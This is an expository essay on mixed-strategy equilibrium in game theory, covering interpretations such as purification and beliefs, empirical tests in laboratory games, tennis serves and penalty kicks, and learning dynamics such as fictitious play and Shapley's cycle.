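An action can have a definite cause and still look random to everyone else. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with battle of the sexes. Suppose each player is in each of three moods equally often, the other player cannot observe the mood, and the mood determines the action. If the row player goes to Bach in two of the moods and the column player in one, they go with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium.

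Rubinstein and Osborne disagree about whether it is believable that people's choices depend on the moods in this example, which have no effect on payoffs. Rubinstein says that people usually give reasons for their choices, and he finds it hard to accept that deliberate choices depend on something irrelevant. Osborne replies that people who choose among equally attractive options often say something like "I just felt like it". Rubinstein objects that such behaviour is fragile. If a manager's decision to offer a discount depends on what she had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often she offers it and upset the equilibrium. Osborne answers that a new pattern could restore the old frequency, for example if she offers the discount when she eats eggs and gets up before 8:00 instead of before 7:30. He concedes that whether people would find the new pattern depends on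 how they adjust.

Rubinstein's last objection matters most for testing. He thinks a modeller who appeals to hidden causes should say what they are, and observes that those who apply mixed equilibria rarely do. Osborne considers naming them unnecessary because everyone has access to countless suitable variables, such as the time the newspaper arrives. That may make the interpretation possible, but unless the modeller names the variable, an observer can check only how often people choose each action.

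John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem removes the indifference by letting the hidden causes slightly affect payoffs. In matching pennies, suppose each player has a slight private liking for heads, so that showing heads gives the row player a bonus of sa dollars and the column player a bonus of sb dollars. The numbers a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the largest possible bonus is s dollars. Each player knows only his or her own number.

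Let p and q be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. The row player expects 2q − 1 + sa from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is therefore strictly better if a is above (2 − 4q)/s, and tails is strictly better if a is below it. The column player, who wins when the coins differ, expects 1 − 2p + sb from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, so heads is strictly better if b is above (4p − 2)/s. Since a and b are uniform,

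p = 1 − (2 − 4q)/s and q = 1 − (4p − 2)/s.

Solving the two equations gives

p = (8 + 2s + s²)/(16 + s²) and q = (8 − 2s + s²)/(16 + s²).

If the largest bonus is ten cents, row players show heads 51.3 percent of the time and column players 48.8 percent. If it is one cent, the figures are 50.1 and 49.9 percent, and both approach one half as the largest bonus goes to zero. Nobody tosses a coin, though: when the largest bonus is ten cents, a row player shows heads if their own bonus is above about 4.9 cents. A row player with a bonus of 8 cents earns about 3 cents more on average from heads than from tails. Only a player whose bonus is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, and the probability of having that exact bonus is zero.

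In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) does the same calculation for battle of the sexes. As the private differences shrink, the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium, but the two pure equilibria also remain, so purification does not help to choose among the three.

Harsanyi's theorem covers almost all finite games. If the private differences are independent across players and have a smooth distribution, almost any mixed equilibrium is the limit, as the differences shrink, of equilibria in which each player takes a strictly best action. The exceptions are special cases, such as a game in which every payoff is zero. Every combination of strategies is an equilibrium of that game, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that the equilibrium reached in the limit depends on which private differences are assumed.

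Under the theorem, the first premise fails in the game people actually play, because their actions no longer have equal payoffs once the private differences are included. Osborne calls this an "elegant response" to the indifference problem. However, the incentives shrink along with the differences. If the largest bonus is one cent, nobody gains more than about half a cent by choosing the better side, so the explanation works only if players respond to very small amounts. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen also argue that the theorem justifies mixed strategies only as a description of how the game looks from outside, not as a reason for a player to randomise.

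The frequencies an observer should see depend on how large the private differences are. If the bonuses run up to a dollar, row players show heads 65 percent of the time and column players 41 percent. A frequency far from one half is therefore evidence against the equilibrium only if the analyst has independent reason to think the differences are small. Individual records depend on how long the differences last. They look like coin tosses if tastes change at random from round to round, but if tastes are permanent, each person always shows the same side, as in Nash's populations.

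### Beliefs about the other player

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat the probabilities as players' beliefs about one another's actions. Each player takes a definite action, and the row player's "mixed strategy" is the column player's uncertainty about what the row player will do. No player has to choose the probabilities, so the indifference problem does not arise.

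They ask what players must know, in the sense of assigning probability one, for such beliefs, which they call conjectures, to form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, it is enough that each player knows both players' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational. Suppose the column player thinks the row player might show heads. The column player knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the row player will choose a best response to that conjecture, so heads must be a best response. The same reasoning applies to every action that either player considers possible, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

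These conditions are weaker than many game theorists had supposed. Players need only mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows the relevant facts. They do not need common knowledge, which also requires each to know that the others know, and so on without end.

Three or more players need stronger conditions. Their conjectures must be common knowledge, and they must share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutually known. Without the stronger conditions, two players may disagree about a third, and Aumann and Brandenburger show that even when they agree, their conjectures may not form an equilibrium. In their example, two people play matching pennies while a third chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In equilibrium the coins match half the time,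 so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. But if the third player thinks that each coin is equally likely to show either side and that the two match with probability 3/4, the bet seems to be worth 2.25 and the third player takes it. Everyone agrees about each coin separately, but the conjectures do not form an equilibrium because the third player believes the coins are linked. Common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior rule out such a link.

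These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. They are also demanding, because people rarely know exactly what others expect of them. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her. But they say they don't want to make too much of this example.

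Osborne and Rubinstein make a different criticism in their lecture notes. If mixed strategies are beliefs, they write, the "predictive content of an equilibrium is weak", because equilibrium then implies only that each player takes some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both best responses. Suppose that in a thousand pairs, every player thinks the opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails, and every row player shows heads. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions can still hold in every pair, because their two-player result concerns what the players know at one moment and does not require their beliefs to match how often people actually show heads.

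This would not trouble Rubinstein, who sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. In his 1991 article, an equilibrium strategy includes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. To predict behaviour, a forecaster must also assume that beliefs are accurate on average. If row players believe that column players show heads half the time, column players must then actually do so, and a frequency test becomes relevant again. But the test could fail because beliefs were inaccurate, even if they formed an equilibrium.

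Whether a set of data counts against the equilibrium of matching pennies therefore depends on the interpretation:

| What players do | Deliberate randomising | Population shares | Private payoff differences | Beliefs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shows heads half the time, with no pattern | Fits | Fits | Fits | No prediction |
| Half always show heads, half always show tails | Conflicts | Fits | Fits if tastes last | No prediction |
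| Everyone shows heads 70 percent of the time | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts unless the differences are large | No prediction |

To test the beliefs themselves, an experimenter has to ask players how likely they think each action is, perhaps paying them for accuracy, and check whether the stated beliefs form an equilibrium. If the experimenter doubles the row player's prize for matching on heads, for example, row players should say that the column player has a 40 percent chance of showing heads. This test doesn't depend on how often column players actually show heads.

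## Tests of mixed equilibrium in the laboratory and in sport

When people play a game with a mixed equilibrium many times, an observer can check three implications of the theory. All the actions a player uses should succeed equally often, the player should choose each action at its equilibrium frequency, and the choices should be serially independent.

Comparing a player's success rates across actions mostly tests whether the opponent is mixing as equilibrium predicts. In matching pennies, if the column player shows heads 60 percent of the time, the row player wins 60 percent of the time when he shows heads and 40 percent when he shows tails, however he mixes. A gap between a player's success rates therefore means that the opponent is off equilibrium and the player could win more by favouring the better action. This test is useful outside the laboratory because an observer can look for such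 gaps without knowing the payoffs. The frequency test requires known payoffs, so researchers use it mainly in experiments.

### O'Neill's card game

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier tests. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both lay down one card at the same time. The row player wins if both cards are jokers or if they are two different number cards, and the column player wins otherwise. The winner gets a nickel. In the only equilibrium, each player lays the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time. The row player then wins 40 percent of the time whatever he lays, because the column player lays the joker 40 percent of the time and any given pair of number cards a combined 40 percent of the time.

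Fifty people played in 25 fixed pairs, 105 rounds each. O'Neill read the results as support for equilibrium. Players chose the joker in 39.4 percent of the 5,250 choices, close to the equilibrium frequency of 40 percent. But row players chose it 36 percent of the time and column players 43 percent, and both rates are too far from 40 percent to be chance if the choices were independent. Individual rates ranged from 16 to 72 percent. If all 50 people had followed the equilibrium, about two of them should have chosen the joker fewer than 32 or more than 52 times, but 14 did.

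James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data player by player in 1990 and rejected equilibrium for many of them. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, later tested the same data for whether each player's choices had equal success rates. They rejected this hypothesis for 10 of the 50 players at the 5 percent level, where two or three rejections would be expected by chance. In one pair, the column player played the joker 72 percent of the time. The row player won 83 percent of the rounds in which he played the joker and 21 percent of the others, but still played it only a third of the time.

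Nash's population interpretation allows individuals to differ, but it does not fit this experiment, because O'Neill's players faced the same opponent 105 times.

Walker and Wooders also rejected serial independence for 15 of the 50 players, using a test that counts runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. Thirteen of the 15 had too many runs, meaning they switched more often than a random device would. Psychologists had long known that people switch too much when they try to produce a random sequence.

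### Changing a player's own payoff

A stricter test changes only the row player's payoffs, which in equilibrium should change only the column player's behaviour. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran this test in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), using a version of matching pennies that people played once.

In Goeree and Holt's basic game, the row player gets 80 cents when the choices match and 40 when they differ, and the column player gets the reverse. Two other versions change only the row player's payoff in the Top-Left cell, to 320 cents in one and 44 in the other.

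| Row player's payoff at Top-Left | Row chooses Top: equilibrium | Row chooses Top: observed | Column chooses Left: equilibrium | Column chooses Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players responded strongly to their own payoff, although in equilibrium they would not respond to it at all. This own-payoff effect, as economists call it, also makes the even split in the basic game weak evidence for equilibrium.

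Top was a sensible choice for the row players. When 16 percent of column players choose Left, Top pays an average of 0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 40, or about 85 cents, against about 74 for Bottom. The column players seem to have expected the row players to go for the large prize, and most of them chose Right, the best response to Top. They came close to their equilibrium frequency, but the theory's explanation was wrong, because the column players would have had no reason to prefer Right if the row players had been mixing evenly.

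These were first attempts without practice. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura (2008) had people play 200 rounds with changing opponents, in twelve games that have only a mixed equilibrium. They compared the average frequencies of the actions with the predictions of Nash equilibrium and four other theories. In quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, which is one explanation of the own-payoff effect. In two others, players respond to small samples of past actions or payoffs. In impulse balance equilibrium, players are pulled toward whatever would have paid more in the last round, and the pulls in the two directions balance. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first and Nash equilibrium last.

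Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Goeree found errors in these calculations and published a correction in 2011. In the corrected results, the four rivals fit about equally well, and Nash equilibrium still fits clearly worst. Impulse balance also had an advantage because it gives extra weight to losses. When they added the same weighting to the other rivals, those fit better than impulse balance. These changes alter the ranking of the rivals, but Nash equilibrium remains last. All of these comparisons use averages, which can hide cycles in play.

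### Forty point games at Wimbledon and elsewhere

Defenders of the theory often argue that students in a laboratory have neither the time nor the incentive to learn to be unpredictable, so Walker and Wooders turned to professional tennis. They model each point as a game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right and the receiver guesses which side to guard. The cells below give the server's chance of winning the point in an example they made up to resemble the data.

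| | Receiver guards left | Receiver guards right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In equilibrium the receiver guards left two thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65 percent of points whether serving left or right. In a real match nobody knows the four probabilities or can observe which side the receiver is mentally guarding. Walker and Wooders could therefore test for equal success rates and serial independence, but not for the equilibrium frequencies.

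Walker and Wooders (2001) watched videotapes of ten long tennis matches, most of them finals, and recorded the direction of each first serve and who won the point. The server's chance of winning depends on who is serving and from which side of the court, so they divided each match into four "point games", giving 40 in all, with about 3,000 serves. They rejected equal success rates for serves to the left and right in one of the 40 at the 5 percent level, when two rejections would be expected by chance. A joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.85, so gaps at least as large as those observed would be common if every receiver followed the equilibrium.

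Serial independence fit the data less well. Taken together, the 40 sequences contained too many runs for random play, which means the tennis champions switched too often, though the departure was smaller than in O'Neill's experiment.

How much the equal success rates prove depends on how large a gap the test could have found. Suppose a server really wins 65 percent of points when serving left and 55 percent when serving right, and an analyst has 40 serves in each direction, roughly the average in these matches. The standard error of the observed difference is

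√(0.65 × 0.35/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) ≈ 0.109,

or about 11 percentage points. A 5 percent test rejects equality only if the observed gap exceeds about 21 points. With a true gap of 10 points, that happens about 15 percent of the time. The analyst would miss a difference that matters a great deal in professional tennis in 85 cases out of 100. Raising the power to 80 percent would take about 375 serves in each direction, far more than any match contains.

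Combining the 40 point games makes departures from equilibrium easier to detect. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver guarded left half the time instead of two thirds of the time, their joint test would reject equilibrium with probability 0.58. In simulations by Gauriot, Page and Wooders (*Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, 2023), that probability was below one in ten when receivers guarded left 60 percent of the time. The 40 point games therefore rule out large errors by receivers, but not moderate ones.

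Critics have also looked for signs of unequal success in the same table. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) reports that the two success rates differ by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 point games, though only two of the differences are close to statistical significance. This adds nothing to the case against equilibrium, because with so few serves, chance alone would produce gaps that large in about 26 of the 40 games even if the true rates were equal.

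Walker and Wooders' sample may also be biased toward equilibrium play. They chose long matches to get more data, and they acknowledge that a match may be long because both players are playing as the equilibrium predicts.

### Counting the players who "follow" an equilibrium

The same lack of power causes a worse mistake when researchers classify individuals as following an equilibrium or not. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, analysed 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. In equilibrium, players choose each action with probability one third, independently in each round. The method tests both the frequencies of the actions and the number of runs, and treats a person as following the equilibrium strategy if neither test rejects. By this count, 305 people (61 percent) follow it.

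But 305 is only the number of people whom the method failed to reject. Someone who plays rock 45 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly is not following the equilibrium, yet with 50 rounds the frequency test would reject that person less than a quarter of the time. About 95 percent of true followers should pass, so the result suggests that at most about 64 percent of the 500 were true followers, and the true figure could be zero.

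The method rejected 195 people, but it would have rejected only about 25 if everyone had followed the equilibrium. Most of the 195 failed only the runs test, which rejected 178 people, while the frequency test rejected 27. As in O'Neill's game and in tennis, the frequencies of the choices were closer to equilibrium than their order was.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football resembles a serve, since the ball travels too fast for a goalkeeper to wait and see where it goes. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. They rejected equal scoring rates at the 10 percent level for five of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, where chance would give about three. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalties and rejected equal scoring rates to the two sides at the 5 percent level for two of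 22 regular kickers, where chance would give about one.

These tests have even less power than the tennis ones. The 22 regular kickers took at most 64 kicks each on average. Gauriot and colleagues also point out that a kicker hardly ever meets the same goalkeeper twice. Each pairing is a slightly different game with its own equilibrium, so pooling the kicks can hide gaps or create them. Chiappori and his co-authors dealt with this by working out which predictions still hold when kicks are pooled. One is that kickers should aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there, and in the data they did.

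The result also depends on which actions the analyst includes. Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025), in *Stop Guessing*, note that earlier studies assumed that both players choose a direction in advance. But some goalkeepers wait for the kicker to move before diving, and some kickers wait for the goalkeeper to move. Bransen and colleagues estimated scoring rates for a larger game that includes these options, using 7,872 penalties, many of them annotated by experts, and calculated its equilibrium. In that equilibrium, goalkeepers dive late 87 percent of the time, but in practice they did so in 38.5 percent of the kicks for which the timing was recorded. The equilibrium also has no kicks to the centre by kickers who pick their spot in advance, but these made up 11.5 percent of all kicks.

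Success rates are also unequal in the larger game. Given how often goalkeepers made each choice, the estimated scoring rates imply that a kick aimed in advance scores about 63 percent of the time at the centre and 76 percent at the kicker's natural corner, while a kick scores 82 percent of the time when the kicker waits for the goalkeeper. These differences don't show that kickers choose badly, because waiting for the goalkeeper is difficult and the players who do it are probably the ones who do it well. Bransen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in ability, which a single table of scoring rates leaves out.

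### Nearly half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues addressed the power problem with data from Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball at major tennis tournaments. After cleaning, they had about 465,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. The older test is unreliable on such data because it uses an approximation that is slightly wrong when a point game has only 30 or so serves, and these small errors add up over thousands of point games. In simulations with 7,000 point games, the test rejected equilibrium every time, even though the simulated receivers followed it exactly.

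Their replacement takes as given how many serves went each way in a point game and how many points the server won in total. If direction makes no difference, the wins are spread over the serves at random, and the probability of each possible number of wins on the left can be found by counting. The analyst records the actual number's position in this distribution as a number between 0 and 1, with a random draw to fill the gaps between whole numbers of wins. The last step tests whether these positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as they should be if equilibrium holds in every point game.

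Because of the random draws, the same data can give different answers, so Gauriot and colleagues ran the test 10,000 times on each dataset.

| Data | Number of choices | Runs that reject equal success rates at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Men, first serves | 226,298 | 0.01% |
| Men, second serves | 86,702 | 2.6% |
| Women, first serves | 110,886 | 44.7% |
| Women, second serves | 41,376 | 16.0% |
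| O'Neill's players | 5,250 | 100% |

Men's win rates are very close to the equal rates that equilibrium predicts. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, men won 65.0 percent of points when serving left and 64.7 percent when serving right. In the made-up example above, this test would reject equilibrium 85 percent of the time if receivers guarded left 65 percent of the time instead of 66.7, an error worth less than one point in a hundred.

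That calculation assumes that all receivers err in the same direction. If half of them guarded left too much and half too little, the errors would largely cancel, and the joint test would be much weaker. But in tests of single point games, gaps of five percentage points, some favouring left and others right, should still make about 6 percent of the men's point games fail at the 5 percent level. The actual figure for first serves was 5.06 percent, and with 7,198 point games the difference is too large to be due to chance. Typical gaps for men must therefore be smaller than five points, at least when averaged over everything else that happens in a match.

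The results for women are harder to interpret. When Gauriot and colleagues split the matches by the receiver's ranking, they clearly rejected equal success rates against lower-ranked women but not against higher-ranked ones. They suggest that guarding the wrong side does more harm against men's faster serves, so men who do it too often don't reach the top tournaments. However, a second test, which doesn't use random draws, rejects equality for women's second serves but not their first, and finds nothing unusual about lower-ranked receivers. Gauriot and colleagues show that this test has much less power, which could explain why it misses some rejections but not why it adds one for second serves.

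The departure is small in any case. If every woman receiving serve in the made-up game made the same error, the test results would correspond to guarding left 65.3 percent of the time instead of 66.7 percent. An opponent who exploited this error perfectly would raise her chance of winning a three-set match from 50 to 51.4 percent.

With this much data, the tests decisively reject serial independence for both men and women. A man who serves right half the time overall will serve right only 42 percent of the time immediately after a serve to the right, and a woman only 34 percent. Higher-ranked men switch direction less excessively than lower-ranked men, but ranking makes no difference among women. Spiliopoulos found that some top men are more predictable than others, according to *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026).

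### Serves as moves in a longer game

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion about success rates. They study players such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, mainly in ten pairings of a server with a particular receiver. Unlike the earlier analyses, theirs allows for serves aimed at the receiver's body as well as left or right. It also treats the server as trying to win the whole service game, a sequence of points that ends when someone has at least four points and a lead of two. Finally, it allows the chance of success to depend on the directions of the previous two first serves, an effect they call muscle memory. For example, a server might be more accurate when repeating a serve, or the receiver might be readier for it.

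If the server uses all three directions in equilibrium, each must give the same chance of winning at any given score and recent history of serves. Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances with a statistical model. For nine of the ten pairings, they rejected the hypothesis that the three directions gave equal chances of winning the point.

Anderson and colleagues then calculated the best serve direction at every stage, assuming that the receiver would not adapt. With this strategy, Nadal's estimated chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71 to about 92 percent. Small advantages add up over a service game. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning the game from 50 to 62 percent. They extended the analysis to 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, and found significant gains from the calculated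 strategy in every one.

Of the three changes, muscle memory accounts for most of the disagreement. When Anderson and colleagues left it out but kept body serves and second serves, they rejected equal chances of winning the point in only two of the ten pairings. Suppose serving left is better after a serve to the right, and serving right is better after a serve to the left. An analyst who pools all the serves will find equal success rates, even though a server who took the previous serve into account could win more often. So Gauriot and colleagues can be right that average success rates are equal even if players miss these opportunities.

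It is less certain that such opportunities exist than the headline results suggest. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues found that recent serves affected the direction of the next serve in nine of the ten pairings, but its success in only two. They suggest that receivers adjust, which cancels the effect on success. But their rejections depend on differences in success that vary with recent serves, and for most pairings the separate test can't distinguish that variation from noise.

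The strength of the rejections also depends on how many conditions the test imposes at once. Anderson and colleagues found that their test statistics grew rapidly with the number of conditions, and they distrusted the most extreme results for the whole service game. When they included only six scores, they rejected equal chances of winning the game in six pairings and equal chances of winning the point in three. At the 5 percent level, chance would rarely produce even two rejections.

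The large gains from better serving deserve the most caution. A strategy that always picks the direction with the highest estimated probability of success will tend to pick directions whose estimates are too high by chance. Anderson and colleagues tested the strategy on 500 randomly altered versions of the estimates, and the gains remained. But the altered versions are centred on the original estimates, so they carry over any chance errors in them. A better check would be to calculate the strategy from some matches and test it on others.

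The two sides also treat serial dependence differently. Walker and Wooders count excessive switching as a failure of equilibrium because they model each point as a separate game. Anderson and colleagues show that if muscle memory makes a serve's success depend on recent serves, players in equilibrium may well switch predictably. Runs tests therefore can't determine whether players are in equilibrium until someone establishes whether this effect is real.

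*Minimax Under Pressure* finds another departure from equilibrium that pooling hides. It studies ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015 and separates pressure points, such as those on which the server could lose the game, from ordinary points. It tests whether all three serve directions succeed equally often and whether servers use each direction in the same proportion on pressure points as on ordinary ones. It rejects this combined hypothesis for six of the ten players at the 5 percent level, and strongly for the group. Most of the rejections disappear when the two kinds of points are pooled. John Isner, for instance, did best from the left-hand side with a wide serve, and he used it more on pressure points than on others.

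This is good evidence that servers' habits change with the score, but weaker evidence that they make mistakes. According to the study, Isner may have been right to save his best serve, if receivers get used to a serve they see often. The study also pools matches against different opponents. Pressure points come up more often against good receivers, so a server who aims differently against them would seem to be responding to pressure.

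### Do athletes bring their skill into the laboratory?

If professionals learn to mix in their own sport, they might also do so in an abstract game. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers came close to the equilibrium frequencies in laboratory games, including O'Neill's card game, while students did not.

Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not reproduce the result. They recruited American professional footballers, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students, and none of the four groups played close to equilibrium. They argue that the professionals could not transfer a skill from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one. If so, the tennis results still hold, but we can infer little from them about how even highly experienced people behave in a new game.

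In 2010 John Wooders, the co-author of the tennis studies, reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data and disputed their finding. Footballers who used an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Correcting in this way brings players' totals closer to the equilibrium frequencies than independent random choices would. By this standard the students came closer to equilibrium than the professionals.

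## Whether play settles at a mixed equilibrium

In professional tennis and in O'Neill's card game, the frequencies of people's choices were closer to the equilibrium prediction than the order of those choices was. According to theories of learning, this can happen when players keep responding to one another. Their play may circle around a mixed equilibrium without ever settling there, but their average choices can still match it.

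### Drift and instability

Each player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among the actions they mix, so one who drifts to different proportions alone loses nothing. Play may still return to the equilibrium, depending on how both players adjust. If the row player in matching pennies drifts to showing heads 70 percent of the time, the column player can gain by always showing tails, and a row player who keeps facing tails does better to show fewer heads.

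In battle of the sexes, once play drifts from the mixed equilibrium, the players' adjustments move it further away. The row player goes to Bach with probability 2/3 in that equilibrium. If this rises to 70 percent, the column player expects a payoff of 0.7 from Bach and 0.6 from Stravinsky and so goes to Bach more often, which makes Bach better for the row player too. Eventually both always go to Bach, or to Stravinsky if the initial drift is in the other direction. A pure equilibrium is more stable if each player's action is the only best response, because a player who drifts from it immediately expects a lower payoff. *Basins of Attraction* describes such equilibria as stable under nearly all learning dynamics. Games like matching pennies are harder cases because they have no pure equilibrium for play to move to.

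### Three ways of adjusting in matching pennies

Under the simplest rule, the best-response dynamic, each player chooses the best response to the other's last action. Suppose the players take turns. Starting from heads-heads, the column player switches to tails, the row player follows, the column player switches back to heads, the row player follows again, and the cycle repeats. Each of the four cells comes up a quarter of the time, as in equilibrium, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every move.

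In a large population where only a few people revise their choice at any moment, the same rule instead makes play spiral in to the equilibrium. Let p be the share of row players who show heads and q the share of column players who do. When both are above one half, the row players who revise choose heads and the column players who revise choose tails. If people revise at rate 1, p rises at rate 1 − p and q falls at rate q. The total distance from equilibrium, |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|, is then p + q − 1, which falls at a rate equal to itself. Similar arithmetic applies in the other three stages of the cycle, so the distance shrinks exponentially throughout.

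Under replicator dynamics, which biologists use for natural selection and economists for imitation, an action spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. In matching pennies this gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p).

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along such a path, so play neither converges to the equilibrium nor drifts away from it. If 90 percent of column players show heads when the row players are evenly split, each share will swing between 10 and 90 percent forever. Over a full loop, though, both shares average one half, their equilibrium value. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) grows at rate 4q − 2 and returns to its starting value after each loop, so 4q − 2 must average zero and q must average one half.

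George Brown proposed the third rule, fictitious play, around 1950 as a method of calculation. Each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as probabilities and chooses the best response to them. Suppose the players start with heads-heads and repeat their last action when two actions look equally good. They then play heads-tails for two rounds, tails-tails for four, tails-heads for six, heads-heads for eight, and so on, each run two rounds longer than the last.

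After 10,000 rounds, the runs are about 200 rounds long, and each player's share of heads is within about one percentage point of one half. This gap is always less than two standard errors, so a standard frequency test would almost never reject equilibrium. But someone who always guessed that both players would repeat their last choices would have been wrong only about 100 times, and a test of serial independence would detect this pattern immediately. However, players who follow this rule rarely switch, whereas the real players switched too often.

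Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every finite two-person zero-sum game. The highest average payoff the row player could have earned by playing a single action against the column player's past frequencies is never below the row player's equilibrium payoff. The lowest average payoff to which the column player could have held the row player by playing a single action against the row player's past frequencies is never above it. Robinson showed that the difference between these two averages goes to zero.

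Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat show in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* that continuous-time fictitious play follows the same path as the best-response dynamic, but more and more slowly. This is because each new moment of play changes a long record less than a short one. Berger (2003) proved in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* that continuous-time fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every game where one player has only two actions, apart from special cases with ties.

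These results concern the record of past play. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, modified fictitious play so that the players' strategies in each period also converge. Learners can therefore come to randomise as equilibrium requires, although they don't under the original rule.

### Rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's cycle

Robinson's theorem applies to ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so the frequencies in fictitious play approach one third each. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that a small change in the payoffs can prevent this. His example amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win gives 1 and a tie or a loss gives 0. The only equilibrium is still for each player to choose each action a third of the time.

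In this game, the best response is to beat the opponent's most frequent past action. Suppose the row player has been winning with rock against scissors. The column player eventually switches to paper, then the row player switches to scissors, the column player to rock, the row player to paper, the column player to scissors, and the row player back to rock. Each run of the same pair of actions eventually lasts about 47 percent longer than the one before, so a full cycle of six runs takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. Because the latest run makes up a large part of the whole record, each action's share of that record keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent instead of settling.

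The players earn more together than they would in equilibrium. One of them wins every round, so their combined payoff is always 1, while in equilibrium they would tie a third of the time and their combined payoff would average 2/3.

A single population that plays rock-paper-scissors against itself can either settle or keep cycling. Suppose that, compared with a tie, a win gains w and a loss costs l. When rock is common people switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Under replicator dynamics, the product of the three shares, which is highest at equilibrium, rises if w is larger than l and falls if l is larger. Play accordingly spirals in toward equilibrium or out toward the edges, where almost everyone chooses the same action for a while. If w equals l, play follows closed loops, as in matching pennies. Best-response dynamics also lead to equilibrium if w is larger, but if l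 is larger they lead to a fixed cycle called a Shapley triangle. (Shapley's own game has w larger than l and still cycles, because its row and column players learn separately.)

People probably give recent rounds more weight than old ones. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in games with unstable equilibria*, studied players who do this. The players' beliefs and strategies keep cycling, but their average play often converges to a limit called the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". When the TASP differs from the equilibrium, an experimenter can use average frequencies to test one against the other.

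### Learning without knowing other players' payoffs

A player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the other players' payoffs, which people often don't know. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if each player can adjust based on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Best-response dynamics, replicator dynamics and fictitious play are all uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

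The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules under which the speed and direction of adjustment depend smoothly on current strategies. Near an equilibrium, the rule must make small errors die away exponentially. The theorem doesn't assume that players are rational or try to raise their payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell illustrate the argument with a game that James Jordan introduced. Three players each show one side of a coin, and each wins by showing a different side from the next player in the circle. In equilibrium they all show heads half the time. Suppose players 2 and 3 are doing so, but player 1 shows heads 51 percent of the time. With a slight change to player 3's prizes, 51 percent would be player 1's equilibrium probability, and a rule that leads to equilibrium would have to leave player 1 there. Since player 1's adjustment can't depend on player 3's prizes, player 1 must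 also stay at 51 percent in the original game, where the equilibrium probability is 50 percent.

By the same reasoning, none of the three players corrects their own error while the others are at equilibrium. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix that describes how small errors change over time. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. Errors die away exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the sum is zero.

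Hart and Mas-Colell contrast their work with Aumann and Brandenburger's work on beliefs. They point out that players who know their own payoffs and everyone's strategy have enough information to be in equilibrium, but not enough to guarantee that they will reach one.

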